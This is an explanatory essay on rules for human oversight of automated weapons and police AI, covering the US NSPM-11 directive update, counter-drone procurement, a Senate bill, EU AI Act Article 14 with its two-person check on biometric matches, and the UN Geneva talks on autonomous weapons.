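In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 provisions should check for a newer text. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct.

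These aims can conflict. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The department is also trying to obtain counter-drone weapons faster. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said there could be no bureaucratic delay against such a fast threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo aims to reform approvals for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Cutting months of paperwork does not lengthen the seconds an operator has to decide whether to fire, and if time is saved by shortening tests, the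 operator may have a less reliable machine to check.

Commentators also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still focus on the drone or missile, while the important choices increasingly happen in software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It proposes explicitly including that software in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The change would matter for a drone defence in which a central program selects the target and a simple interceptor follows its instructions. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to a complete overhaul.

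*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill from June 2026 would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that records be kept of how the weapons selected their targets. The bill would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

The draft's most useful proposal for comparing people and machines is a central record of failures and near misses. The record would include some mistakes that someone caught in time, which inquiries into shootdowns leave out. The bill would give an important testing role to the Pentagon's operational test office, even though the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

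### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a more detailed approach to human oversight but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not apply to a missile battery, but it usually applies to a police camera system. Most SOC tools are also not subject to its strictest rules. The Act treats some AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count.

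Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so the Act does not require human approval of every output. Organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

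Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, because a reviewer who knows about the bias may still be unable to tell a true alert from a false one. A ShotSpotter reviewer, for example, may be unable to tell a firework from a gunshot. Article 14 would be easier to enforce if it also required companies to measure how many planted errors trained reviewers catch in the time available.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes picking out wanted people in a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception could cover many of the systems where a mistaken match would do the most harm.

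If two reviewers like the one in the worked example judged independently and both had to approve an action, false actions would fall from 70 to about 4, but the number of attacks stopped would also fall from 177 to 159. A second reviewer would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about four times as harmful as a false action. That may be true for a wanted thief, whom the police can look for again tomorrow, but it probably isn't for someone about to carry out an attack.

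The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because two people tend to find the same lookalikes difficult. Officers in London settled most of their false alerts by speaking to the person. British police are outside the Act, but an EU force under the two-person rule would apparently need both confirmations before stopping someone to talk, so the reviewers would have to decide without the most useful evidence.

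The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. In an urgent case they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the results if the request is refused. Police can therefore act quickly, while someone outside the operation makes the final decision. Asking for permission later works for a camera search because police can stop the search, but it would not work for an action that can't be undone, such as a missile launch.

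These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to the high-risk uses discussed here from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Police forces and suppliers can find the current dates in the latest version of Article 113.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A UN group of government experts discusses military systems outside the AI Act in separate talks in Geneva, under a convention on conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. It was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 review conference, without deciding beforehand whether the agreement would be binding. The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specific to them is in force. A decision to negotiate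 one would bind no country until countries had agreed on a text and ratified it.

Governments disagree about the standard as well as its legal force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain's defence ministry refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Control" seems stricter than "oversight" or "judgment", but none of these phrases specifies how long a person must have to decide or how many machine errors they should be able to catch. Two governments could therefore accept the same wording even if one gives its operators a minute to approve a shot and the other only two seconds to veto it.

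Compliance with a more precisely worded rule would be harder to verify. Many air defence systems can operate with or without human validation, so inspecting the equipment would not show which mode a crew used in combat. Records of each engagement could show this afterwards, but few armed forces would willingly give them to a rival, because they would also reveal how quickly the system detects a target and what it fails to recognise.
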